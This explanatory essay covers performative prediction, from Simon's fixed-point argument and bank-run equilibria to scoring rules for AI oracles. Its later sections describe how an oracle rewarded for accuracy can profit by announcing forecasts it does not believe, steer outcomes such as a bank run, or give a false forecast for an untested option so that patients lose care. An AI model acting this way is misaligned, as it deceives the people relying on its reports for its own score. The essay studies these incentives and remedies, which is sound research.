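If the forecaster announces 30%, the officials do nothing and the epidemic comes, but if she announces 90%, they act and prevent it. No number she announces will be right, however well she understands the disease and the officials. In Simon's square, R runs along the top edge to the middle and then jumps to the bottom edge, so it never touches the diagonal.

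Only a downward jump in R can leave the forecaster with no correct answer. Suppose depositors run on a bank only if the forecast chance of failure is above 50%, and the chance is 10% without a run and 70% with one. Here R jumps upwards, and forecasts of 10% and 70% would both come true. A rising R may therefore have several fixed points, although *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that there is only one if the outcome never moves by more than a fixed fraction, below 1, of any change in the forecast. Because an abrupt self-defeating response can rule out every correct forecast, Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed that a correct public forecast is possible in most self-defeating cases, not all.

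Sharp thresholds are common in institutions. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off. But if the threshold is slightly uncertain, a correct forecast can exist again. Suppose the chance that officials act rises steadily from 0% at a forecast of 40% to 100% at a forecast of 60%. R then slopes down instead of jumping, and a forecast of 50% is correct because officials act half the time.

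That forecast is correct but rather bad, because half of the epidemics still happen when officials could have prevented them all. It would be better to tell officials that the chance of an epidemic is 100% if they do nothing and 0% if they act, though conditional forecasts like these have their own problems.

### The attack on continuity

The Norwegian mathematician Karl Aubert argued that Simon was wrong to use continuous variables. People vote in whole numbers, so a vote share changes in steps, and Brouwer's theorem does not cover functions that change in steps. Aubert also accused Simon of trying to establish a fact about society by pure mathematics, and said the proof was unnecessary because published election forecasts had come true before. The dispute was partly about academic manners. In *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, Aubert (1984) complained that in many universities the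 best way to silence a colleague is to cite a deep theorem.

The cosmologist John Barrow took up the argument about steps in the 1990s, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The economist Steven Durlauf thought this missed the point.

Aubert and Barrow are right about the theorem, but the gap is easy to repair when many people are involved. Take an election with 1,000 voters in which the forecast is a whole number of votes for one candidate. Suppose that raising the forecast by one vote never changes her actual total by more than nine. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high, and a forecast of 1,000 cannot be too low. So if no forecast is exactly right, some forecast must be too low while the next one up is too high. Moving from one to the other changes the difference between total and forecast by at most ten votes, nine from the total and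 one from the forecast. One of the two forecasts must therefore be within five votes, or half a percentage point, of the result it produces.

Whether a public forecast can still come true therefore depends on the size of the steps. When millions of people each decide a tiny part of the outcome, the steps are usually too small to notice. But in the epidemic example, a single decision moves the outcome from certain to impossible, so rounding won't help.

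Aubert's other complaints are weaker. Simon proved only that a correct forecast exists if R is continuous and bounded. Whether R is continuous in a given election depends on the voters. Past successes are good evidence that some public forecasts can come true, but they don't show which kinds of reaction would make a correct forecast impossible.

### When the forecast changes what people know

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a difficulty that does not depend on officials with thresholds. Jordan's standard was a statistically correct forecast, which must get the odds right but not necessarily each event. In a model of people trading under uncertainty, such a forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This is surprising because more data would normally help a forecaster.

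An invented seaside town shows how a forecast can become false because people react to it. Windsurfers know in advance which weekends will be windy, and they book more hotel rooms on those weekends. Bathers want calm weather but don't know when to expect it, so rooms cost more on windy weekends. If a forecaster publishes the rule that high prices mean wind, bathers will stay away when prices are high and come when they are low. If this exactly offsets the changes in the windsurfers' bookings, rooms will cost the same every weekend, and the rule will be false. But if the forecaster announces that prices are unrelated to the wind, bathers will stop looking at prices, rooms will again cost more on windy weekends, and the announcement will be false too.

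The bathers' behaviour can change abruptly when prices change only slightly, because they can learn everything from even a small difference in price but nothing from equal prices.

The example also depends on a coincidence. With a few more windsurfers, rooms would still cost slightly more on windy weekends, and the published rule would hold. In a rational expectations equilibrium, everyone's expectations are correct given what prices reveal. Allen and Jordan (1998), in *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, give a simple counterexample with no such equilibrium, but also report that almost all smooth economies have one under some further assumptions. The lack of an equilibrium is therefore less of a worry for forecasts drawn from prices, but Jordan's earlier warning still applies to a forecaster who uses a wider range of data.

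### Random forecasts

Even if no single forecast is right, a forecaster can build a calibrated record by choosing among several at random. Suppose the epidemic forecaster tosses a coin each year and announces 50% for heads and 50.1% for tails. The officials act only when she announces 50.1%, and there is an epidemic only when they don't act. Over a hundred years there will be about 50 epidemics, so her record will look calibrated to anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest per cent, because they all round to 50%.

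Perdomo proves that something like this is always possible, for any R, however badly it jumps. The standard is stricter than ordinary calibration. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let x be what the forecaster knows about the case. For every test c in some chosen collection, the average of

c(x, p) × (y − p)

must be close to zero. If c is always 1, this only requires the average forecast to equal the average outcome. Other tests pick out particular cases, so that the forecasts also have to be right on average for, say, large cities, or in years when the forecast was high.

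The forecaster does not need to know R to meet this standard. She records her errors, y − p. Before each new forecast, she looks for a value of p at which her past errors cancel out, giving more weight to errors from similar cases and similar forecasts. In the epidemic example, she raises her next forecast when an epidemic follows a low one and lowers it when a quiet year follows a high one, until her forecasts cluster around 50%. After enough rounds, she stops learning and picks at random among the forecasting rules she has used. Her remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves it.

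This answers Palacio-Vera's objection, because the forecaster learns from outcomes and never has to estimate how much people believe her. But it requires many rounds in which people react the same way. A school system that makes predictions about thousands of students might meet that condition, but someone who forecasts epidemics or a national economy probably could not.

Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that are continuous in p, which cannot treat 50% and 50.1% very differently. The officials do treat them differently, so anyone who sorted the hundred years by the exact forecast would find an epidemic after every 50% and none after any 50.1%. The record looks calibrated only to people who distinguish between forecasts less finely than the officials do.

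The forecasts also don't help anyone tell a bad year from a good one. When an event happens half the time, the variance of the outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is also the Brier score of someone who says 50% every time. The random forecasts score (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 after heads and (0.501 − 0)² = 0.251 after tails. They are no better than always saying 50%, so they explain none of the variation. Yet the forecaster knows what will happen as soon as the coin lands, so she could write 100% or 0% in a private notebook and be right every year.

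In this example, no fixed announcement would earn a better Brier score. Always announcing 100% would prevent every epidemic but earn the worst possible score, 1. Perdomo uses a different example to show that a calibrated forecaster can do badly even on accuracy. There, the true chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast is right here either, and mixing 50% with something slightly higher again gives a calibrated record and a score of about 0.25. But a forecaster who announced 0% would make the true chance 1% and score 0.01.

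Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such a setting has to steer outcomes as well as predict them. But the Brier score is no guide to which outcome to steer toward. Announcing 100% would also score 0.01, and it would make the event almost certain to happen instead of almost certain not to.

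## If several forecasts would come true, which one is given?

The 1954 theorem shows that a correct public forecast usually exists, but there may be several. In that case, a forecaster who wants only to be right has no basis for choosing among them, even though the choice can determine what happens.

### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Suppose a bank's depositors ignore any forecast of failure up to 20%, and the bank then has a 5% chance of failing. Above 20%, a higher forecast leads more of them to withdraw, and the chance of failure rises in a straight line until it reaches 90% at a forecast of 60%. It stays at 90% for all higher forecasts. Between 20% and 60%, the response function is

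R(p) = 5% + 2.125 × (p − 20%).

Forecasts of 5%, 33.3% and 90% would all come true. The 33.3% forecast is the solution to p = R(p) on the sloping stretch. If a forecaster picks one of these figures and publishes it for a hundred such banks, about 5, 33 or 90 of them will fail, depending on the figure, and her record will be calibrated in each case.

The middle forecast, 33.3%, is unstable. If depositors react as though the forecast were 34%, the chance of failure becomes 34.75%, so a forecaster who updates her figure to match moves further from 33.3%. Dybvig (2022), in *Multiple Equilibria*, explains stability with a ball on a curved surface. After a small push, a ball at the bottom of a dip stays nearby, but one on top of a hill rolls away. The 5% and 90% forecasts are like dips, and 33.3% is like the hilltop between them.

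### Why a sound bank can fail

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard explanation for such a response function. The example below follows the paper's structure but uses invented numbers. A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank, which invests the money. The investments pay $2 per dollar if the bank holds them to the end, but only $1 if it sells early. Twenty depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which twenty, so the bank lets anyone withdraw $1.25 early.

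If only those 20 people withdraw, the bank sells $25 of its investments. The other $75 grows to $150, and each of the remaining 80 depositors gets about $1.88. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying 80 people. More generally, if a share w of the depositors withdraws early, each person who waits gets

2(1 − 1.25w) / (1 − w) dollars,

or nothing once w reaches 80%. This falls below $1.25 when w is above 60%. A depositor who doesn't need her money early should therefore wait if she expects fewer than 60 people to withdraw, and rush to the bank if she expects more. The model has two stable equilibria, meaning situations in which each person is doing what is best for them given what everyone else does. In one, only the people who need money withdraw, and in the other, everyone does.

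The investments in this model carry no risk. Dybvig calls this a feature, because everybody already knew that a bank with bad assets could fail. The model shows how a run can also destroy a sound bank, as in Merton's parable. He also recalls that introductory courses of the time taught students to distrust any model with more than one equilibrium because such a model can't make predictions, a problem that forecasters of bank runs also have in practice.

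Diamond and Dybvig's preferred remedy is government deposit insurance. A depositor who is sure to get her money back has no reason to join a run, whatever she expects others to do. Full insurance would flatten the bank's response function at about 5%, leaving only one correct forecast.

### Sunspots

Without insurance, something has to determine which equilibrium occurs. Diamond and Dybvig attribute a run to a shift in expectations, which "could depend on almost anything". Costas Azariadis (1981) and David Cass and Karl Shell (1983) showed how an irrelevant event can cause such a shift. Cass and Shell called these events sunspots, after a nineteenth-century theory that real sunspots drove the business cycle. In a sunspot equilibrium, people respond to an event that matters only because they expect one another to respond to it. If every depositor believes that the others will run on the bank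 when astronomers report a large sunspot, each is right to run too.

Dybvig also uses sunspots to answer the objection that nobody would put money in a bank if they expected a run. He argues that people may still find an account worth having if they expect a run only on the rare days when the signal appears.

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, adds that a run must start with something that nearly all depositors see and believe others see. A widely read forecast meets this requirement at least as well as a sunspot. A forecaster with enough readers could therefore determine whether a bank survives without knowing anything about its finances.

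*Lecture 3*, a set of university lecture notes on bank runs, records the economist Gary Gorton's objection that a theory in which any event can start a run is empty and untestable. Gorton's studies of American banking panics before 1914 found that the panics tended to follow bad economic news, which suggests that depositors were not reacting to arbitrary signals. But bad news can both be evidence that a bank is weaker and give depositors a reason to expect one another to run.

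### When small private differences leave one equilibrium

In 1998 the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that multiple equilibria can depend on the unrealistic assumption that everyone has exactly the same information. They studied speculators deciding whether to attack a fixed exchange rate, but the argument also applies to bank runs. Let a bank's strength, s, be the largest share of depositors whose withdrawals it can survive. Suppose that a depositor who waits gains $1 if the bank survives and loses $3 if it fails. If everybody knows that s is 50%, everyone waiting and everyone running are both equilibria.

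Now suppose each depositor sees the bank's strength with a small private error. Some banks are so weak that they will fail even if nobody withdraws, and a depositor who sees such a bank withdraws whatever the others do. A depositor who sees a slightly stronger bank knows that many others have probably seen one that weak and will withdraw, so she does too. The same argument then applies to a bank slightly stronger than that, and so on. A reverse argument starts from banks strong enough to survive even if everyone withdraws and works down, and the two meet at a single cutoff, so depositors withdraw if the strength they see is below it and stay if it is above.

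A depositor whose own reading is exactly at the cutoff can't tell how many others saw something worse. To her, every share of withdrawals from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so she puts the bank's chance of survival at s. She is indifferent between waiting and withdrawing when

s × $1 = (1 − s) × $3,

which gives s = 75%. Banks stronger than that survive and weaker ones fail, and sunspots no longer matter.

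This result holds when people rely mainly on their own observations. Several equilibria can return if public information is precise enough compared with private information, and a trusted forecast that everyone reads is public information of this kind. Small disturbances don't always remove sunspots, either. In Allen and Gale's (2003) model of banks and asset markets, people's need for cash varies slightly at random, and the only equilibria that survive this disturbance are those with sunspots.

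### Which forecast does repetition reach?

Forecasters usually publish a forecast, see what happens and adjust the next one, rather than solving for every fixed point and picking one. The simplest way to adjust is to forecast whatever happened last time. In the bank example, suppose the forecaster covers enough similar banks to observe the failure rate accurately.

| Round | Forecast, starting at 30% | Forecast, starting at 35% |
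|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 49.3% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 67.3% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 90.0% |

Both sequences end at a correct forecast. Whether 5% or 90% of the banks fail depends only on whether the sequence starts below or above 33.3%.

Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from it by b, the slope of R at that point. Forecasting the last outcome each time therefore converges to the point when b is between −1 and 1. The slope is 0 at both 5% and 90%, so both attract nearby forecasts. It is 2.125 at 33.3%, so a nearby forecast's distance from that point more than doubles each round.

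Another method is to forecast the average of all past outcomes. After t rounds, the new outcome makes up only 1/t of the average, so the forecaster's distance from the fixed point changes to

new distance = old distance × (1 − (1 − b)/t).

If each forecast is the average of past results, its error shrinks towards zero whenever the slope b is below 1, even if b is far below −1. In the earlier election example, where the slope was −1.5, using the last result as the next forecast moved the forecasts away from the correct 50.8. Averaging the past results instead gives forecasts of 52, 49, 51.25, 50.9 and 50.8.

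Averaging therefore corrects overreaction in a self-defeating forecast. It doesn't help with the bank's middle fixed point, where the slope is above 1, and it can be very slow when the slope is just below 1. If the slope b is 0.9, nearly half the original error remains after a thousand rounds.

### Learning in macroeconomics

George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja made this kind of analysis standard in macroeconomics, notably in their 2001 book *Learning and Expectations in Macroeconomics*. Many models assume that households and firms already have correct expectations. Evans and Honkapohja asked whether people could arrive at them by estimating, say, average inflation from past data, when their estimates also affect inflation. They call an equilibrium expectationally stable if gradual learning leads back to it after a small disturbance. When people are estimating a single number, the equilibrium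 is stable only if the slope of the response is below 1, as with averaging.

Economists have used this test to narrow down the equilibria in models that have several, since people are unlikely to reach an equilibrium that learning moves them away from. In the bank example, the test rules out 33.3% but leaves both 5% and 90% as possibilities.

When the slope is exactly 1, every forecast can be a fixed point. Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) modelled this case in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, using an event whose probability equals the public's average belief about it. They simulated 500,000 people who began with random beliefs and then averaged the outcomes they saw. Almost all disagreement disappeared within 75 rounds, but people converged on a different probability in each simulation because a few chance outcomes at the start had a lasting effect. The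 probability they settled on was correct each time, although nobody could have worked it out beforehand.

Evans and Honkapohja hold that correct expectations can emerge if the environment stays the same for long enough. Bouchaud and Farmer doubt that it stays the same that long. In a fuller version of their model, beliefs never settle because older people die, newcomers arrive with their own beliefs, and everyone gives more weight to recent events.

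### Repeated retraining

Machine-learning engineers face the same dynamics when they retrain a model on new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analysed repeated retraining, in which a company trains a model, uses it and trains the next model on the resulting data. A model is performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged.

They present one of their examples as a biased coin, but it can also describe a lender. Suppose the lender at first assumes every applicant has a 50% chance of defaulting, while the true rates are 70% in one group and 30% in another. It then trains a model and charges riskier applicants more. For each percentage point a prediction is above 50%, the group's default rate rises by a quarter of a point, and for each point below 50%, it falls by a quarter of a point.

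The first model predicts rates of 70% and 30% for the two groups, but using it moves the actual rates to 75% and 25%. Retraining on those figures moves the rates to 76.25% and 23.75%, and with further retraining they settle at about 76.7% and 23.3%. The predictions are then correct, and the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to about 53.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data don't react too strongly. Let ε measure how much the data shift when the model's parameters change, β how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the training loss, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. After k rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most

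(εβ/γ)^k × the original distance,

so retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1. This ratio plays the same role as the size of the slope b. The theorem doesn't cover the bank, whose response is too steep between 20% and 60%.

Once a model is stable, its users have little reason to suspect that another one was possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it.

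### Stop-gradient training

Most modern AI systems learn through many small adjustments, each in the direction (the gradient) that would most improve the score. A public forecast p can improve its Brier score by moving closer to the true chance q, or by changing q. Stop-gradient training blocks the second route by treating q as fixed during each adjustment. With q fixed, the derivative of the expected score is 2(p − q). An adjustment of size η then gives

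new p = p − 2η(p − R(p)).

Each step moves the forecast part of the way towards the outcome it has just produced, so the forecast stops changing only when p = R(p). If the steps are small enough and the slope of R at a nearby fixed point is below 1, the forecast converges to that point, as it does with averaging.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, point out that training on one observed outcome at a time works this way on average, because the software treats each outcome as given. Engineers can easily lose this protection if they try several learning methods and keep the one with the best total score, because they may select a method that steers outcomes.

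Treutlein and Hudson consider a stop-gradient oracle safer than one that optimises its influence, because it reports what it believes and doesn't select a fixed point to serve a goal. Which fixed point it reaches depends on where training begins and on the details of the procedure. The result can still be disastrous, as it was for the bank forecasts that began at 35%. Treutlein and Hudson therefore recommend the method for cases where the only fixed point is safe, or where a randomly chosen one probably would be.

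### Six forecasters in a laboratory

Real people don't follow these simple learning rules exactly. In an experiment published in 2009, Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes and two colleagues had groups of six people forecast a price for 50 rounds, with the price depending on their own average forecast. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, give the details. In one type of market, higher forecasts raised the price, as they do for shares:

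price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise.

In the other, higher forecasts lowered it, as they do for crops:

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

The noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both markets had a single equilibrium price of 60, and their slopes were equally steep, at about 0.95 and −0.95. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not other people's forecasts. They earned up to 1,300 points a round for accuracy and nothing if they missed by 7 or more.

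If everyone had repeated the last price, both markets would have approached 60 at the same slow pace. Instead, prices in the crop-like markets usually settled within about ten rounds, while prices in the share-like markets swung widely and, in some groups, were still fluctuating at the end. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) describes this contrast as typical of such experiments.

The payments help explain the difference. Suppose all six people forecast 70, which is 10 too high. In the crop-like market the price is about 50.5, so everyone misses by almost 20 and earns nothing. In the share-like market the price is about 69.5, so everyone misses by about 0.5 and earns about 1,294 of the 1,300 points. Almost any shared forecast is nearly correct there, so the reward for accuracy gives people little reason to return to 60. Participants in the share-like markets also followed trends, typically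 adding about two-thirds of the latest price change to their forecasts, while those in the crop-like markets on average did not.

Each market in the experiment had only one equilibrium, so the results show how people approach an equilibrium but not how they choose between several. They do suggest that a response function with a slope just below 1 can behave much like one with many fixed points.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues then gave the same task to groups of six AI agents, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now well out of date. Like the people, the agents followed trends in the share-like market but not in the crop-like one. GPT-4's prices quickly settled slightly above 60 in the share-like market, at least when the agents could see their reasoning from the last three rounds or more. GPT-3.5 produced a long bubble. It began to turn when one agent lowered its forecast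 by 2.5, although its written reasoning still predicted a rise. The researchers put this down to the randomness they had built into the agents' answers.

### Accuracy leaves the choice open

As with the stock market oracle, an instruction to be accurate doesn't determine which of the bank's three correct forecasts to give. Across a hundred such banks, forecasting a 90% chance of failure instead of 5% means 85 more failures. Whatever determines the choice, whether a line of code, a starting value or the oracle's own preference, has power over the outcome.

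Scoring the oracle can favor one self-fulfilling forecast over another. A correct forecast p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better. This is 0.048 for 5% and 0.09 for 90%, so an oracle seeking the best score would choose 5%. But if a run made failure 97% likely instead of 90%, the high forecast would score 0.029, and the same oracle would choose that forecast and cause the run. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows that, for a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring fixed point under any proper scoring rule is always either the highest or the lowest.

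One could instead tell the oracle to give the correct forecast with the best consequences. Almost everyone would want it to forecast 5% for the bank. But a forecast that raises a share price helps sellers and hurts buyers, and one that draws investors to a company may hurt its rivals. Rubi and Johannes object that an oracle needs the right values to choose the better outcome, and avoiding that requirement was a main reason for building an oracle instead of an AI that acts.

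### Reporting a range fixed by a rule

In June 2026 Heitzig proposed that an oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule its designers fix in advance, so that the oracle does not have to choose between correct answers.

Let C be a set of probabilities and f(C) the chance of the event if the oracle announces C. Readers may act on only part of the answer. If the oracle says "5% to 30%", for example, some may prepare for 30%. Heitzig therefore considers every smaller set C′ that readers might take from C, including the empty set, which stands for no forecast at all. The operator

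F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}

collects all the outcomes that could follow. The oracle reports the smallest set for which F(C) = C, called the least fixed point. However readers narrow this answer down, the resulting chance is still in it, and it contains no probability that some such reading wouldn't produce.

A larger C has more subsets, so enlarging C never shrinks F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a least fixed point for any operator with this property and, unlike the 1954 theorem, doesn't require continuity. One generally finds this fixed point by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until nothing new appears.

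The result is simplest if the oracle may report only unbroken ranges. Suppose that R is continuous and never falls, and that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. Heitzig proves that the oracle then reports the range between the chance of the event without a forecast and the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach starting from that chance.

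Suppose the bank's chance of failure without a forecast is 30%. Applying the rule gives 30%, then 26.3–30%, then 18.3–30%, and finally 5–30%, where it stops. The next table also includes an alternative that Heitzig calls even-handed. It is the smallest such answer that contains every correct single forecast and the no-forecast chance.

| Chance of failure without a forecast | Least fixed point | Even-handed answer |
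|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5–90% |
| 30% | 5–30% | 5–90% |
| 35% | 35–90% | 5–90% |

When depositors are initially calm, the rule gives a single number and has no downside. When they are nervous, its answer is much vaguer. A depositor who hears "35–90%" learns that the bank is in danger but not whether a run is likely or nearly certain. The even-handed answer is the same in all three cases, so she can't tell from it whether the bank is calm or close to panic. For the earlier epidemic, where no single forecast was correct, the rule gives an uninformative range of 0–100%.

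The answers can also be awkward if a range unsettles people. In a worked version of Heitzig's founder example, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all come true, and uncertainty moves her chance of success towards 40%, her chance without a forecast. If the oracle may report any set, the least fixed point is roughly 10–26% plus a few isolated values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because repeated forecasting from 40% never reaches them, whereas the even-handed answer, 10–90%, includes both.

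Heitzig's rule removes the oracle's discretion if its estimates of f are honest and accurate. But the oracle has to estimate what would happen after many answers that it never gives, and only the answer it gives can be compared with an outcome. Heitzig lists this estimation as an open problem. The problem is especially serious near the bank's unstable point, where raising the estimated no-forecast chance from 33% to 34% changes the answer from 5–33% to 34–90%. An oracle that wanted a particular outcome could get it by slightly changing an estimate that nobody can check.

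A range as wide as "5–90%" also leaves each depositor still guessing whether the others will run. The next thing they all notice, such as a rumour, a queue or a senator's letter, may then determine whether they do.

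## Would an oracle rewarded for accuracy report what it believes?

An oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to make events easier to predict. It can earn a higher reward by publishing a forecast it knows is wrong if that makes the outcome more predictable, even when only one forecast would come true.

### When a false forecast scores best

Suppose optimistic forecasts attract investors, so that a new company's chance of surviving the year is R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p when a trusted oracle forecasts p. The only correct forecast is 60%. The expected Brier score is still a penalty for error plus a term for how unpredictable the event is, but the forecast now affects both terms.

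| Forecast announced | Actual chance of survival | Penalty for error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Lower scores are better. An oracle that announces 100% is wrong by 20 points, which adds 0.04 to its score. But the announcement also raises the company's chance to 80%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and subtracts 0.08. The total score for announcing a probability p is 0.3 − 0.1p, which keeps falling as p rises, so the oracle does best by announcing 100%, a forecast it doesn't believe.

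The company may be pleased, but its investors hear that it is certain to survive when it has a one in five chance of failing. For a slightly weaker company, with R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the correct forecast is 40%, but the best-scoring one is 0%, which cuts the company's chance of survival to 20%.

An honest forecast can also score best and do great harm, as in the earlier bank example. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy does better by announcing a run whenever the run would make the bank more than 95% likely to fail. If the run would make failure 99% likely, announcing it scores 0.0099, while the calm forecast of a 5% chance of failure scores 0.0475 (lower is better).

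One could give the oracle an extra point whenever the bank survives. A private forecaster can't affect survival, so the bonus wouldn't change her best report and the scoring rule would still be proper. A public oracle would now strongly prefer the calm forecast. But the bonus also gives it a stake in the outcome. If it earned the same bonus whenever a company survived, it would tell investors that the weaker company was certain to survive, when the true chance would be 70%.

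### How large the errors can be

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only honesty earns the best expected score for a private forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, proves that every such rule, including the Brier score, can reward a false public forecast. This can happen even when the response function has a slope below 1 and a single fixed point.

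This happens because a small error barely lowers the oracle's score. If the oracle announces 61% for the first company, the true chance becomes 60.5%. The half-point error lowers the expected score by 0.000025, but the company's fate also becomes slightly more predictable, which raises the score by about 0.001, some forty times as much. The correct forecast can score best only if the response function is flat there, or if a small change in the odds at that point makes the event no easier to predict, which for the Brier score happens only at 50%. The paper proves that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, there is zero probability that a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both correct and best-scoring.

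The errors do have limits. Let L be the steepest slope of the response function, in either direction. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

|p − R(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5| ≤ L/2.

If L is 0.1, the forecast can be off by at most 5 percentage points, and if L is 0.5, by at most 25. When L is below 1, the forecast is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the only fixed point. In simulations, the worst cases reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes. The distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. A new oracle with little influence therefore has little reason to mislead, but an oracle that many people trust may have more.

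For a yes-or-no event, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if its designer knows an upper limit on L. The rule has to penalize errors heavily compared with the gain from a more predictable outcome. It can do this at every forecast only if the stakes rise exponentially from one end of the probability scale to the other. To keep the error below one percentage point when L is 0.5, the paper's kind of rule would penalize the same small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. An AI trained on such a rule might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and that with three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

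### Fines and repeated cases

Punishing false forecasts helps less than one might expect. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an auditor who is more likely to catch a forecaster the further the forecast is from the truth. Let p* be the correct forecast and b the slope of a rising, straight response function, and let the expected fine be (k/2)(p − p*)². If k is greater than 4b − 2, the best forecast under the Brier score is

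p = p* + b(2p* − 1) / (k + 2 − 4b),

or the nearest possible probability if this is below 0 or above 1. For the first company, it comes to 0.6 + 0.1/k. The oracle announces 70% if k is 1 and 61% if k is 10, but no fine, however large, gets it to announce exactly 60%. The expected fine for a small exaggeration is tiny too, so it never quite cancels the gain.

Chan suggests replacing the score with a fixed fee and the threat of a fine. The forecaster then gains nothing from a predictable outcome and minimises the fine by being honest. This could work for a consultant whose files a court can demand. But an auditor who knows how far a forecast is from the truth has little need for the forecast, and Chan notes that it's unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI.

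Chan's model of self-defeating forecasts is less convincing. In it, a confident election forecast makes the race closer. If a candidate has an 80% chance before any forecast is published, announcing 80% lowers that chance to about 69%. Chan counts 80% as the honest report and any other figure as manipulation. But a forecast of about 73% would match the candidate's chance after publication, so some of what Chan calls manipulation is just allowing for people's reactions.

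Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest scoring only the penalty for error and ignoring unpredictability. For the first company, that penalty is zero at 60% and nowhere else. A single outcome can't separate error from bad luck, so the method needs several similar cases with the same forecast. If the oracle announces f for n cases and the event happens in a share s of them, its score is

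(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the gap that chance would produce on average. If the oracle announces 100% for ten such companies and eight survive, it scores 0.04 − 0.018 = 0.022. Over many such groups, its score would average 0.04, the true squared error.

This removes the reward for making events predictable, but it doesn't help with a one-off event such as a presidential election. It also gives all three of the bank's correct forecasts the same perfect score, so an oracle would have no reason to avoid the one that causes a run.

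### Separate forecasts for each action

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No single forecast is correct for these patients, and the best-scoring one is 70%, which leads staff to withhold the care. Conditional forecasts might seem to avoid this problem, because a forecast of what will happen if the hospital gives the care doesn't depend on whether it does.

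Now suppose the staff ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the option with fewer predicted deaths. If the oracle honestly forecasts a 20% death rate with extra care and 90% without, the staff give the care, and the oracle's expected Brier score is 0.16. If it instead forecasts 95% with extra care, the staff withhold the care, so the false forecast is never tested. The oracle is scored only on its accurate 90% forecast, and its expected score is 0.09, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

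Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead her to the best option. She could sometimes choose at random, which would test every forecast, but here that would mean withholding care from some patients who need it. She could also reward the oracle for good outcomes instead of accuracy, but in general that brings back the problem of giving it the right values.

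Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. These rewards always add up to zero. A forecaster that steers the staff towards a more predictable option improves its rivals' scores as much as its own, so it gains nothing.

The staff also need a rule for when the forecasters disagree, and the simplest is to believe the more favourable forecast for each option. Suppose forecaster A falsely claims that 95% would die with extra care, while B truthfully says 20%. The staff believe B and give the care. A's expected Brier score is 0.72 and B's is 0.16, so A finishes 0.56 behind. If both tell the lie, the staff withhold the care and the forecasters tie, but either could then get ahead by telling the truth. Making a bad option look good also fails, because the staff would choose that option and the outcome would expose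 the error.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option she would most prefer if she knew the truth, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones of this kind can achieve this. Forecasts for the options she rejects are less reliable, since a forecaster may lose nothing by getting them wrong. She can correct this by choosing at random among options she finds acceptable. She can handle a long list of options by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half is better, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

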